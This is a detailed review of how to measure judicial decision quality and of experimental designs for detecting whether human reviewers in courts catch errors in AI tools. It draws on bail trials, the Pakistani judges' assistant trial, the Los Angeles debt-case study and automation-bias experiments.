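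Some assumptions are easier to defend when courts assign cases to judges at random, as in a study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe. The judges in such courts see the same mix of defendants, but some are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants in 100, of whom 13 miss court, and a strict judge releases 80, of whom 10 miss court. If the lenient judge would also release everyone whom the strict judge releases, the ten extra defendants include three who miss court, a rate of 30%. This method can't show how many of the ten defendants whom even the lenient judge jails would have missed court, so the researchers had to simulate several possible outcomes for such defendants.

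A randomised trial of the tool avoids part of the problem. If chance decides which cases come with a risk score, both groups contain about the same number of defendants who would come to court if released. If 68 defendants are released and come to court in one group, and 54 in the other, a researcher can infer that judges jailed about 14 more such defendants in the second group, without knowing which ones or how many were jailed in each group. Scoring the tool on its own is harder. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that when a judge in their trial imposed cash bail, nobody could observe what the defendant would have done if released on a signature.

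Rearrest is also a flawed measure because it depends on what the police do as well as what the defendant does. Many crimes go unreported, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* cites evidence that the gap between offending and arrest isn't random. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will be rearrested more often for the same conduct, and a judge who jails more of them will look like a better predictor. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in failure to appear, which depends less on policing.

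### Omitted payoffs

Even complete outcome data wouldn't show whether a decision was right, because judges consider more than risk. Economists call this the omitted payoff problem. Suppose two convicted defendants each have a 10% chance of reoffending, one after shoplifting and the other after a serious assault. The judge jails only the second, because the crime was more serious. If that sentence is scored as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend, it will be marked wrong nine times in ten, even if the judge estimated the risk perfectly. If a risk score had recommended release, the same scoring would also count the judge's override as a mistake. *Judging facts, judging norms* describes the same mismatch, in which courts use factual predictions about reoffending to make normative judgments about bail and sentencing.

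Researchers can reduce the problem by studying decisions for which the law allows only a few considerations. Bail decisions fit this description better than sentencing decisions, but the allowed considerations depend on local law. In the jurisdiction that *Simple rules for complex decisions* analyses, a defendant's threat to public safety is not legally relevant. A judge there who releases someone likely to be rearrested but certain to come to court has followed the law, yet scoring her on rearrests would count against her.

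*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes another approach, weighting each outcome, and detention itself, by the harm it does. In the example of the two judges, the one with the risk score had six fewer missed court dates but needlessly jailed 14 more people. She did better only if jailing a person needlessly does less than 6/14, or about 43%, of the harm of a missed court date. Many people would say that it does far more. The data can't show which view is right, so any single "quality" figure for bail decisions depends on a judgment about how much weight to give needless detention, and a study that reports such a figure should state that weight.

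### Appeals and reversals

Appeals are a convenient measure because courts already count them and they exist for almost every kind of case, but they miss errors that nobody challenges. A losing party will usually appeal only if they suspect an error, can afford to challenge it and think the case is worth the trouble. In Los Angeles, only 6% of defendants in debt-collection cases respond to the lawsuit. Someone who never responded is unlikely to appeal when the court enforces a debt that was too old to sue over. A court could therefore have every defect in the audit and still have hardly any appeals.

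People also appeal correct decisions because they dislike the result, which makes changes in quality hard to detect from appeal rates. Suppose wrong judgments rise from 4% to 6% of cases, and one in ten of the people harmed appeals. There would be 20 more wrong judgments per 1,000 cases but only two more appeals. In the Pakistani district courts that Mehmood and colleagues studied, appeals averaged 19.35 per 1,000 resolved cases, with a standard deviation of 19.66 across districts and years. With that much variation, two more appeals could easily go unnoticed, even though wrong judgments had risen by 50%.

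Appeals are most likely to miss the kind of error that is most worrying with AI summaries. If a summary leaves out a witness and neither the judge nor the lawyers notice, nobody will raise the omission on appeal. AI could also reduce appeals without improving decisions, since a well-written judgment may persuade the losing side that a strong appeal is hopeless. Mehmood and colleagues report that appeals fell slightly where more judges had the assistant. This is some evidence against a large increase in obvious mistakes, but only weak evidence that judges checked as carefully as before.

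Reversals are more informative because a second court has looked at the decision and disagreed with it. But they come only from appealed cases, and a higher court may reverse a careful judge because it reads the law differently. They also arrive late, and by then a court may well be using a different tool. Mehmood and colleagues counted only appeals within the trial-court system, and they expect that reversals may take several years to appear in useful numbers.

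### Ratings of written quality

Researchers can rate a written judgment as soon as the judge finishes it. The easiest ratings to produce count features of the text, such as its length or the difficulty of its sentences. Mehmood and colleagues also counted references to statutes and precedents as a measure of legal argument, though an invented citation would raise that count as much as a real one.

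They used a language model for a fuller rating. The model, GPT-5-mini, compared a judgment written before the trial with one that the same judge wrote afterwards, and scored the pair from −2 to +2 for clarity, presentation of the facts, legal reasoning and overall quality. To validate it, they gave the two lawyers the same scale and the same 90 pairs, without saying who had written the judgments or which came first. Leaving out ties:

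| Comparison | Agreement on the better judgment |
|---|---|
| One lawyer and the other | 73.0% |
| The model and the pooled ratings of both lawyers | 70.6% |
| The model and the lawyers, where both lawyers agreed | 75.9% |
| GPT and Gemini, a model from another company | 70.0% |

The model agrees with a lawyer about as often as another lawyer does. With at most 90 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points or more, so the gap between 70.6% and 73.0% means little. Mehmood and colleagues call the measure informative but noisy, which seems fair for what it rates. The lawyers and the model compared the texts of two different cases. They could judge from the text how clearly a judgment set out the facts, but not whether those facts matched the evidence or whether the judge had overlooked an exhibit, so a fluent judgment that relied on a false summary could score very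 well.

A language model might also favour prose that a language model helped to write. This is a risk in this trial because the assistant and the grader are both OpenAI models, and judges with the assistant submitted judgments containing more text that a detection tool classified as AI-generated. An overall agreement rate can't rule out this bias. Suppose lawyers compare 100 pairs, each with one AI-assisted judgment and one unaided judgment, and prefer the AI-assisted one in 50. The model disagrees with them on 30 pairs. If those disagreements split evenly, the model also prefers the AI-assisted judgment in 50 pairs. If the model favours the AI-assisted judgment in 25 of the disagreements and the unaided one in 5, it prefers the AI-assisted judgment in 70 pairs. Agreement is 70% in both cases, but in the second the model's results show a large improvement in quality that the lawyers don't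 see.

Using a grader from a different company helps only if the two models don't both favor the same polished style. A better check would be to group the pairs of judgments that the lawyers compared by how much AI-generated text each judgment contains, then see whether the grader picks the AI-assisted judgment more often than the lawyers do. Smooth prose can sway lawyers too, so some of them should also have the case file.

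## Which study designs can detect a decline in review quality?

To detect a decline, researchers have to compare assisted review with unaided review of similar files, and the tool has to be wrong on enough of those files to show who notices the errors. Both requirements are hard to meet at once. Trials in working courts can provide a fair comparison, but usually nobody knows which outputs were wrong. In a laboratory, researchers can plant as many errors as they like, but often the participants aren't judges and their decisions affect nobody.

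| Design | What chance decides | What researchers can learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors in closed files | Who gets the tool and which outputs contain an error | Error-detection rate and over-reliance | How people check when the decision counts |
| Access by person | Which reviewers get the tool | The full effect of having it, including new habits | Missed errors, if the tool is rarely wrong |
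| Display by case | In which cases the reviewer sees the output | The effect of the output on the same reviewer's decisions | Habits that carry over between cases |
| Order of presentation | Whether reviewers answer before or after seeing the output | Whether seeing the output first sways the answer | The effect of having the tool at all, unless there is an unaided group |
| Tool accuracy crossed with workload | How often the tool is wrong and how much time reviewers have | The conditions in which checking gets worse | Modest differences, unless the study is very large |
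| Staggered rollout | When each court gets the tool | Effects over months of real work | Long-run effects, once every court has the tool |
| Before-and-after comparison | Nothing | Whether results changed | Why they changed |

### Seeded errors in closed files

The most direct test uses closed court cases. Researchers run the AI tool on the case files and alter some of its outputs, for example by changing a payment date or removing a witness from a summary. They then randomly assign reviewers to work with or without these outputs, which lets them calculate both the error-detection rate and over-reliance.

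Researchers should also choose at random which outputs to alter. A tool's natural mistakes are probably concentrated in files that people also find hard, such as bad scans. If each reviewer gets errors in a different six of 40 files, some reviewers see a correct output for each file and others see a wrong one. Researchers can then compare reviewers' accuracy on the same file with and without the error, so the file's difficulty can't explain the difference.

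The main weakness of seeded errors is that they may not resemble real ones. A false date, for example, is easy to plant but may also be easy to spot. Seeded errors may also be more frequent than real ones. If a study plants errors in six of 40 files (15%) but the real tool errs on 5% of items, reviewers may become more suspicious in the study than at work.

Sometimes errors get into real cases without anyone planting them. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022), a survey of experiments on how judges decide, describes a study of sentencing in Maryland. The records showed both the true criteria for the state's sentencing guidelines and the criteria the judge had seen, and the two differed in about 10% of cases. Assuming the errors were random, the researchers found that judges readily went along with those that lowered the recommended sentence and tended to correct those that raised it, though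 not fully. These errors did not involve AI, but researchers could study a risk score with a data-entry error in the same way, as long as they could recompute the correct score.

### Giving the tool to some people, or showing it in some cases

Randomly assigning a tool lets a study measure all the effects of having it, such as new habits and lost practice. Mehmood and colleagues randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani judges into three groups. One got the assistant and training in how to use it, another got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third took only the general course. Comparing the two groups that took the general course shows the effect of access to the assistant, while comparing the two that had the assistant shows the effect of the training.

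Not everyone with access to an AI tool uses it. If only half do, a fall of 15 percentage points in the users' accuracy shows up as a fall of 7.5 points for the whole group. Court statistics can dilute the effect further because they combine the work of many judges. Mehmood and colleagues note that experiments are rarely large enough to detect effects on a court's actual output. Their own trial was large enough to study how many cases courts resolved, but it had no list of known errors, so it can't provide an error-detection rate.

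Researchers can instead randomly choose the cases in which a judge sees the AI's output. The same judge decides both groups of cases, so differences between judges can't explain the result. Ben-Michael and colleagues set out three conditions for this design. Whether the judge sees the output must not depend on the characteristics of the case. Every kind of case must have some chance of being in either group. And the defendant must not know whether the judge saw the output, since a defendant who hears that a computer rated him high-risk might behave differently for that reason alone.

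The Dane County bail trial met these conditions by showing the score only in even-numbered cases. It covered 1,891 cases but only one judge, so its results describe how one person responded.

### How many errors a study needs

Suppose unaided reviewers are right on 85% of the items that the tool gets wrong, and researchers want to know whether assisted reviewers fall to 70%. By the usual standards, they accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of finding a real one (the power). The number of AI-wrong items they need in each group is:

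*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.85 × 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.30] / (0.85 − 0.70)² ≈ 118

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to the two standards. If the tool errs on 5% of items, researchers need about 2,360 items per group to get 118 with errors.

Seeding errors makes the study much smaller. If each reviewer gets six seeded errors and the correlation between one reviewer's answers is 0.1, the study needs about 30 reviewers per group. Some reviewers are more careful than others, so six answers from one person carry less information than one answer each from six people. To make up for this, researchers have to multiply the original 118 items by 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.5, which gives 177. Adding more errors per reviewer helps less and less. With twelve each, the study would still need 21 reviewers per group, and the tool would look much less reliable than it is.

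Time savings are easier to detect than a decline in review quality because every item provides a measurement of time, while only the items the AI gets wrong show whether reviewers miss its errors. Suppose unaided reviewers take 50 seconds per item, with a standard deviation of 50 seconds, and the tool saves a quarter of that time. If the items are independent, about 250 per group are enough to detect the saving. At a 5% error rate, the tool is wrong on only 12 or 13 of those 250 items, and the chance of detecting a fall in reviewers' accuracy on them from 85% to 70% is about 15%. The researchers would probably report a significant time saving and no significant loss of accuracy on those items, even though assisted reviewers missed twice as many of the tool's errors.

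This comparison is slightly oversimplified, because some people read much faster than others, so one person's times are strongly correlated. Researchers can remove much of that variation by comparing times on the same cases or by first measuring how fast each person works without the tool.

The Los Angeles trial shows the same imbalance. Worledge and colleagues found a time saving so large that chance alone would produce one of that size about once in four billion experiments, but for over-reliance they could report only a "general trend". Each group had 204 case reviews covering seven requirements, or 1,428 judgments, and the reported accuracy figures imply that the tool was wrong on only about 104 of these. The errors ranged from about 27 on the last payment date to about four on the sworn declaration. Their total is below the 118 in the example, even before allowing for several answers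 coming from the same person.

Detecting smaller declines requires far larger studies. To detect a fall from 85% to 80%, researchers need about 900 items per group that the AI got wrong, or about 226 reviewers with six seeded errors each. If the true fall is 15 points but only half of the assisted group uses the tool, they need about 420 items instead of 118. A finding of "no significant difference" therefore doesn't mean that reviewers checked as well as before. With 12 or 13 wrong items per group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 32 points either way, which is compatible with anything from a large improvement to a large decline.

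### Raji and Liu: the design can change the response

A study that shows a judge the AI's output in some cases and not others works only if what she sees in one case doesn't affect her decisions in the others. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption. Raji and Liu argue that it is doubtful when one person decides all the cases. A judge who sees a score in half of her cases may ignore it in all of them to be consistent. She may also start guessing the score in cases where she can't see it.

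In the version of their model in which exposure makes a judge more responsive, the chance that she follows a recommendation she disagrees with is:

*J* = *b* + *a* × (share of her past cases in which she saw the output)

*b* is the judge's starting level and *a* is the effect of exposure. For example, a judge might have *b* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.4, and use a tool that recommends detention for 10 percentage points more defendants than she would detain alone. If she sees the output in every case, *J* is 0.6 and detention rises by 6 points. If a trial shows her the output in half of her cases, *J* is 0.4 and detention rises by 4 points in the cases where she sees it, so the trial understates the effect of full adoption by a third.

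The trial can also overstate the effect of full adoption. In the version where the judge has limited capacity to act on warnings, full adoption makes her less responsive because she sees twice as many. With *b* = 0.5, *a* = 0.4 and half of all defendants flagged, the trial would find an increase of 4 points, but full adoption would produce an increase of 3. If seeing the tool's mistakes makes her less responsive, the result depends on how accurate the tool is during the trial, though she often can't learn of mistakes about defendants she has jailed.

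Raji and Liu's solution is to randomise judges as well as cases, so that some judges see the output in all of their cases and others in none. They illustrate this with two otherwise identical judges. Real judges differ, so a trial would need many of them. The trial would also be more informative if some judges saw the output in a third or two thirds of their cases.

To see how much this could matter, Raji and Liu used the Dane County data to simulate several judges who followed these rules. Dividing exposure differently between the judges changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but made little difference for white men. The simulation shows how large the bias could be if judges follow these rules, not whether they do. The Dane County researchers had checked for such carry-over and found no significant sign of it. Raji and Liu reply that the check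 varied only the order of cases, not the share with a score, so it couldn't have detected a habit that depends on that share. They seem right, and data from a single judge who saw the score half the time can't settle the matter.

The argument concerns following advice, but it probably applies to checking too. A prosecutor who gets an AI summary for every second file stays in practice by reading the other files in full, but one who gets a summary for every file may lose that practice. If so, a trial that randomised by file would find a smaller decline than would occur if the office used summaries for every file. A study with many seeded errors could also underestimate the decline, because people learn from the errors to distrust the tool.

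### Varying the order, the tool's accuracy and the workload

Researchers can randomly assign reviewers to write down an answer before or after they see the AI output. But writing an answer first can itself change how carefully people decide. Engel describes an experiment in which judges showed less bias when they had to spell out their reasons before deciding. To study an office where the AI memo arrives first, researchers therefore need a group that sees the memo before answering and an unaided group for comparison.

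Other experiments can vary both the tool's accuracy and the reviewers' workload, using four groups to cover every combination. For example, the tool could be right on either 95% or 75% of items, and reviewers could have either four minutes per case, as in the Los Angeles court, or ten, as in the experiment with law students. Worledge and colleagues suggest that a shorter limit might hurt reviewers without the tool more than those with it, which would make the tool look better. A shorter limit could also hide how much time the tool saves, since everyone might use all the time available.

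This design can also distinguish automation bias from overload if it includes unaided groups at both time limits. If a shorter limit makes unaided reviewers miss as many additional errors as assisted reviewers do, time pressure explains the decline. If assisted reviewers miss more additional errors than unaided reviewers do, they may be using the tool to replace checks they no longer have time for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-suggested annotations and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Time pressure doesn't always make legal decisions worse, though. In an experiment that Engel cites, law students under time pressure were more likely to apply the law straightforwardly, although less confident in the result.

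The drawback of this design is that it needs a large sample. To show that time pressure harms assisted reviewers by 15 points more than unaided ones, researchers need about four times as many items that the AI got wrong, in total, as they need to show a 15-point difference between two groups.

### Staggered rollouts and before-and-after comparisons

A court system that plans to give every court a tool can choose at random which courts get it first. Researchers then compare courts that have the tool with courts that are still waiting, over the same months. If administrators choose the order, the first courts may be the most enthusiastic or the best staffed, and those differences, rather than the tool, could explain the result.

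Mehmood and colleagues used waves of this kind for individual judges, but had to change their plan partway through. In February 2024 they randomly divided 980 judges into 488 who got access at once and 492 who had to wait. Another 205 judges then asked to join because they wanted the assistant. Mehmood and colleagues explain in an April 2024 update that they could not add these judges to the waiting group, because the judges had not been randomly assigned to it. Instead, they pooled them with the 492 and randomly divided all 697 again. Of these, 349 would get access in September, and 348 would serve as the control group until November.

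Under that plan, late applicants made up about 29% of the control group but only about 12% of the judges with earlier access. Because late applicants were probably unusually keen on AI, a fair analysis has to compare judges within the same draw. The trial also could not measure the effect of a year of use, because once the control group got access in November, there would be no unaided judges left for comparison.

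A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of an AI tool from the effects of anything else that changed. For example, debt-collection filings in Los Angeles have risen since the start of 2022. If the court there adopted an AI tool and the court's error rate then rose, the cause might be the tool or the heavier caseload. Researchers can compare the change with the change in similar courts that don't use the tool, but this helps only if the courts would otherwise have changed in the same way. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 22 observational studies of risk assessment instruments, which rated more than half of the studies at serious risk of bias.

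### Why results may not carry over to real courts

People who know that researchers are watching probably check more carefully than usual. The effect is probably larger for reviewers who use AI, because they can choose not to read the file, while unaided reviewers have to read it anyway. Studies would then underestimate the decline in ordinary work. Researchers can reduce this problem by getting consent at the start and then collecting data unobtrusively for several months, until people stop thinking about the study.

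**Colleagues may share the tool's output.** A judge with the tool may run a search for a colleague in the control group or pass on a useful draft. If a fifth of the control group gets the tool's help this way, a true difference of 15 points will be measured as 12. Mehmood and colleagues protected their assistant with a password for this reason, though control-group judges could still have used public chatbots. Assigning whole courthouses to one group or the other is a better way to limit sharing. But colleagues in one courthouse tend to work alike, so researchers then need many courthouses, not just many judges.

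**Law students may not behave like judges.** In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the same case materials to 31 American federal judges and 91 students from elite law schools. They varied how sympathetic the case was and which side the law favored. Judges' decisions were strongly associated with sympathy but not with the law, and students' decisions showed the opposite pattern. In *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, Holste and Spamann (2025) conclude that we can plausibly learn about real courts only from fairly realistic experiments, particularly those with real judges.

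That is a serious objection to using students to study bail or sentencing. It is weaker when the task is checking whether a file contains a signed declaration, which leaves little room for sympathy. Worledge and colleagues also point out that law students often become clerks and that the Los Angeles court is considering giving this work to clerks. But their students were new to the task, while court staff often have months of experience and feedback from judges. That experience might help staff spot the tool's errors, or it might make them quicker to approve files that look familiar.

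Recruiting enough judges is difficult. The seeded-error study in the example needs about 60 reviewers, nearly twice as many judges as Spamann and Klöhn had. With 31 judges, it would have only about an even chance of detecting a fall from 85% to 70%. Researchers could get more data from each judge by having her review some files with the tool and some without. But that would reintroduce Raji and Liu's problem, because what she sees in one file may affect how she reads the next.

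**Short studies miss habituation.** The Los Angeles experiment lasted four hours, including 80 minutes of training. Someone who uses a reliable tool for a year may see hundreds of correct outputs in a row and gradually stop opening the sources. Worledge and colleagues, who are planning a year-long study with the court, say that long-term use could lead to either over-reliance or under-reliance. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a study in which a sentencing tool's recommendations became less influential over time.

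The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's early interactions with a system strongly shape how they use it later. A seeded error in the first file could make a reviewer cautious for the rest of the day, so researchers should place the errors at random. In a long study, they should measure the error-detection rate in the first weeks and again after several months.

**Feedback can make participants unrealistically accurate.** Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a laboratory study in which people predicted reoffending about as well as a commercial risk tool, but they learned after each prediction whether they had been right. People did considerably worse in studies without immediate feedback. Judges rarely learn so quickly, if ever, whether they were right, so a study of review quality should not tell participants which errors they missed until the end.

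### Is it ethical to seed errors in live cases?

Live cases would give the most realistic results, because reviewers would know that their decisions counted. But in the example, 30 assisted reviewers would each be given six seeded errors and would miss 54 of the 180 in total. In live debt cases, up to 54 people might therefore have a ruling against them based on a false fact planted by researchers. It is hard to see how a court could justify that, even if the study later helped it protect many more people.

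A court could reduce the risk of planting errors in live cases by having someone who knows where they are remove them before the judge signs. But if that person missed one, it would still harm someone, and the extra step would delay the case. It would be safer to plant the errors in closed files, give those files new names and dates, and mix them into the ordinary queue so that reviewers can't tell which files are tests. That wastes some staff time but puts no real party's case at risk. Reviewers should agree in advance to receive some files with planted errors. The warning may make them more careful for a while, which is another reason to run the study for months.

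Even experiments without planted errors can be hard to run in a working court. Engel notes that assigning similar cases to different conditions may be ethically or politically impossible, and that a true control group may not be possible. Court administrators may also find the best design too disruptive, or lose interest before the researchers have enough data. He adds that people seldom deal with the courts, and that how they feel the court treated them affects their willingness to obey the law later. A party who learns that chance decided how a judge handled his case might therefore lose trust in courts generally.

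Randomly assigning access to a tool is easier to defend when nobody knows whether the tool helps, especially if the control group gets it later. Mehmood and colleagues obtained approval from ethics bodies in Zurich and Karachi. The Los Angeles experiment used public records of cases the court had already decided, and its review board confirmed that formal approval was not needed. Neither study planted errors. Courts can also learn from routine audits of their own decisions, which involve no deception.

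### What a convincing study should report

A reader should be able to find at least the following:

- **The comparison.** The study should state what chance decided, how many reviewers were in each group, whether they were judges, prosecutors, staff or students, and how their time per file compared with ordinary work.
- **The tool's errors.** It should give the number of items the tool got right and wrong, separate natural errors from seeded ones, and separate false statements from omissions.
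- **Four accuracy figures.** These are the accuracy of assisted and unaided reviewers on items the tool got right, and the accuracy of both groups on items it got wrong. They need margins of error that allow for several answers coming from the same person.
- **The reference standard.** The study should explain who decided what the right answers were, how often they disagreed, and whether they had seen the AI output.
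- **The smallest decline it could detect.** Researchers should calculate this for the AI-wrong items before they collect data. A calculation for some other outcome doesn't help. The April 2024 plan for the Pakistani trial, for instance, calculated power for whether judges attended the course.
- **Actual use over time.** The study should report how many people with access used the tool, how long they had been using it, and whether their error-detection rate changed between the first weeks and the last.
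- **Time.** Researchers should report time spent on the source documents separately from time spent on the AI output, and give it alongside the error-detection rate for the same reviewers.

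## What happens when people judging a case are shown wrong AI advice?

Experiments on this, mostly with members of the public, show that wrong advice can lead people to misjudge cases they would otherwise have judged correctly. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments in which people judged defendants with the help of a supposed AI system. The experiments varied whether people saw the AI's assessment before or after giving their own, because officials who use such tools usually see the tool's assessment first.

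### Judging before or after the AI

The first experiment had 150 Spanish participants, of whom only 12 had worked or studied in the field of justice. Each read three short criminal cases (a homicide, threats and a trespass). Every case came with seven witness statements, which all suggested guilt or all suggested innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. The researchers set its rating to match the witness statements in the first two cases and to be wrong in the third, where it contradicted them. They did not tell participants how accurate the AI was.

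Participants were randomly assigned to one of two groups. The 76 people in the first group saw the AI's rating of the probability of guilt, clicked a button to confirm or modify it, and then gave their own judgment with the rating no longer on the screen. The 74 in the second group gave their own judgment first, then saw the rating and confirmed or modified it. Participants could choose a high, medium or low probability, but the AI's rating was never medium.

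| | AI rating first | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment correct in the case with the wrong rating | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Own judgment correct in both cases with right ratings | 63.2% | 35.1% |
| Accepted the wrong rating | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Correct when confirming or modifying the wrong rating | 34.2% | 43.2% |

People in the second group first judged each case before seeing the AI's rating of it, so their first judgments can stand in for those of unaided reviewers. Measured against those judgments, over-reliance was 66.2 − 36.8 = 29.4 percentage points. The comparison is imperfect because, by the third case, this group had already seen the AI's ratings of two others.

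Of the 150 people, 125 rejected the AI's wrong rating, an error-detection rate of 83%, but only 58 replaced it with the right one. The other 67 chose "medium", halfway between the AI and the witnesses. Counting only rejections would have missed these 67 answers, which were most of the wrong ones.

Judging the case before seeing the wrong rating didn't help much either. In the group that did this, 49 people were right before they saw the rating and 32 were right afterwards. The group's final answers were still nine points better than those of the group that saw the rating first, but the difference was not statistically significant. With groups this small, the margin of error is about 16 points either way, so the experiment can't rule out a useful benefit.

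Agudo and colleagues preregistered their second experiment, recording their plan before they collected data. They recruited 260 Spanish speakers from several countries and gave each of them nine cases, three with wrong ratings. They removed the more ambiguous witness statements, leaving five clear ones per case, and asked participants for their own judgments on a scale from 0 (low probability of guilt) to 100.

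The main result held up. When the witnesses suggested innocence and the AI wrongly suggested guilt, people who saw the AI first put guilt at 28.2 on average, against 18.1 for people who judged first. When the witnesses suggested guilt and the AI wrongly suggested innocence, the averages were 70.8 for people who saw the AI first and 79.8 for people who judged first. Seeing the wrong rating first therefore moved average judgments by nine or ten points, but they stayed on the correct side of the scale.

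Contrary to the prediction, people who judged first were not significantly less likely to accept wrong ratings. In that group, 21.1% accepted at least one of the three wrong ratings, compared with 24.2% in the other group. With the wrong ratings on screen, 31.3% of those who judged first got all three cases right, compared with 29.5% of the other group, which was also not a significant difference.

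Correct ratings helped much less than in the first experiment, moving average judgments two to three and a half points towards the correct end. Agudo and colleagues infer that correct AI support is less beneficial than it may seem. That inference looks weak, because correct advice can add very little when the witnesses all agree. It might help much more in a hard case.

### Why people gave way, and what the experiments leave open

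Both groups read the witness statements before they saw the AI's rating, so nobody depended on the AI to find the evidence. If they read the statements properly, they had already seen the evidence against the rating, so this is the strong form of automation bias.

Agudo and colleagues think the likely mechanism is anchoring, in which people start from the AI's rating and don't adjust it far enough. The many "medium" answers fit this explanation, but they also fit the possibility that people treated the AI as an eighth witness who might know something the others didn't. To separate the two, researchers could show some participants a rating they know is random. If it moved judgments as far as the AI's rating did, anchoring would be the better explanation.

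Agudo and colleagues defend their use of laypeople by citing earlier work in which laypeople and professionals behaved alike. Spamann and Klöhn found that judges and law students behaved differently, which is a reason to doubt that defense. Judges might be harder to sway than laypeople because they have practice at weighing testimony and must give reasons for a ruling, but their caseload might make them easier to sway. The experiments also can't show whether a judge with a 300-page file would stop reading it, because every participant had the evidence on one screen.

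### Why some studies find little influence

Two sets of experiments seem to give conflicting results on how much people follow risk scores. In the first, *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019), 103 Americans each read 50 short descriptions of real Florida defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. They then saw a computer's prediction, with a note that it was right for 68% of defendants, and answered again. They changed only 390 of their 5,150 predictions, or 7.6%.

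Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, found a much stronger effect. Their 554 participants estimated the risk that a defendant would be arrested or miss court before trial, in steps of ten percentage points. One group saw a risk score alongside the description and the other did not. Green and Chen measured the score's influence on each defendant's estimate as:

influence = (*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*)

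Here *t* is the average estimate of people who saw the score, *c* is the average estimate of those who did not, and *r* is the score itself. An influence of 0 means people ignored the score, and 1 means they adopted it. The average influence was 0.61, so people gave the score more weight than their own view.

Much of the gap comes from how the researchers measured influence. Suppose someone would put a defendant's risk at 30% without advice, but sees a score of 50% and settles on 42%. Green and Chen would record an influence of 0.6. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked for a yes or no, and this person would probably say "no" both before and after seeing the score, so those researchers would record no change.

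The 7.6% figure is a share of all 5,150 cases, including 3,692 in which participants already agreed with the computer and so had no reason to change their answer. They disagreed with it in the other 1,458 cases and switched to its answer in 340 of those. That is 23%, about three times the overall figure. In the remaining 50 changes, participants moved away from advice they had agreed with.

Whether people answer before seeing the advice probably matters too. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' participants answered first and could still see their answer while they reconsidered, whereas Green and Chen's participants could start from the score. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that the 68% figure may also have made people less willing to follow the advice. No experiment varied all of these features, so nobody can say how much each contributes.

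Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite both studies as evidence that algorithmic advice has a modest effect in the laboratory. The changes in accuracy were modest, but an influence of 0.61 isn't. In the study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, accuracy rose only from 60.2% to 61.6%, a net gain of about 72 correct predictions. Since 390 predictions changed, about 230 must have gone from wrong to right and about 160 from right to wrong.

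The score's influence also differed by the defendant's race. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimate, Green and Chen found an influence of 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. A reviewer who resists high scores more for one group than for another is checking the tool selectively, even if its average influence on her looks reasonable.

None of these participants could look anything up. They had the same few facts the computer used, plus the defendant's race in Green and Chen's study, so the studies measure how people weigh a prediction, not whether they verify it.

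### Wrong output from language models

It is hard to find experiments that gave serving judges or prosecutors language-model output with known errors, and there may be none. The Pakistani trial gave judges an AI assistant but did not track known errors. In the Los Angeles trial, Worledge and colleagues compared how reviewers responded to right and wrong output, but the reviewers were law students.

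It would be risky to fill the gap with the results above, because Agudo and colleagues' AI gave a rating with no reasons, while a language model can produce two pages of fluent argument for the wrong conclusion. Such an argument might persuade more people, but it also gives a careful reader more to check, especially if it cites its sources. The experiment with 2,784 annotators in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that the result may depend on who is reading, since people with more favourable attitudes to AI were less likely to correct its mistakes.

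### Why people miss rare errors more often

In Agudo and colleagues' experiments, the AI was wrong a third of the time. Most courts would refuse to buy a tool that inaccurate, but people may be more likely to miss each error a more accurate tool makes. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in visual search, where people scan an image for a target such as a weapon in a suitcase or a tumour on a scan. When targets are rarer, people miss a larger share of them.

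Signal detection theory offers one explanation. If almost every output is right, a slightly odd one is probably right too, so a sensible reviewer demands stronger evidence before she rejects it. Suppose she can tell right outputs from wrong ones fairly well (*d′* = 2) and wants to make as few mistakes as possible, whichever kind they are. If the AI is wrong on a share *e* of outputs, her best threshold is:

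*c* = ln[(1 − *e*) / *e*] / *d′*

| Share of AI outputs that are wrong | Best threshold (*c*) | Errors caught | Errors missed per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.35 | 74% | 86 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 46% | 54 |
| 5% | 1.47 | 32% | 34 |
| 1% | 2.30 | 10% | 9 |

The reviewer's skill is the same in every row. As the tool improves, she catches a smaller share of its errors, but fewer errors get through in total. So a falling error-detection rate doesn't prove that a court's decisions are getting worse, though it does make human review a weaker safeguard for the people whose files the AI gets wrong. It is hard to call the review meaningful oversight when, at a 1% error rate, she catches one of the 10 errors in every 1,000 outputs.

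The reviewer's threshold also depends on which mistake she more wants to avoid. If she considers a missed error ten times as bad as a false alarm, she should catch 75% of the errors made by a tool that errs 5% of the time, rather than 32%. She would also wrongly reject about 89 correct outputs per 1,000, up from about 6. A court can therefore offset some of the effect by telling reviewers which mistake matters more, provided it gives them time to deal with the false alarms.

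The second, less reassuring explanation is that someone who has opened 200 sources and found nothing wrong may stop opening them. She then has less information, so her sensitivity and her willingness to object both fall. The real figures would then be worse than those in the table. Telling her to be more suspicious wouldn't help much, because she would be guessing.

There is little direct evidence on how far this applies to legal advice. In a second study, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues gave some people mostly correct advice at the start and others mostly wrong advice, and told everyone the true outcome after each case. The two groups later changed their predictions about equally often. But each group had only 20 people, and getting a run of good advice within 50 cases is very different from getting good advice for a year.

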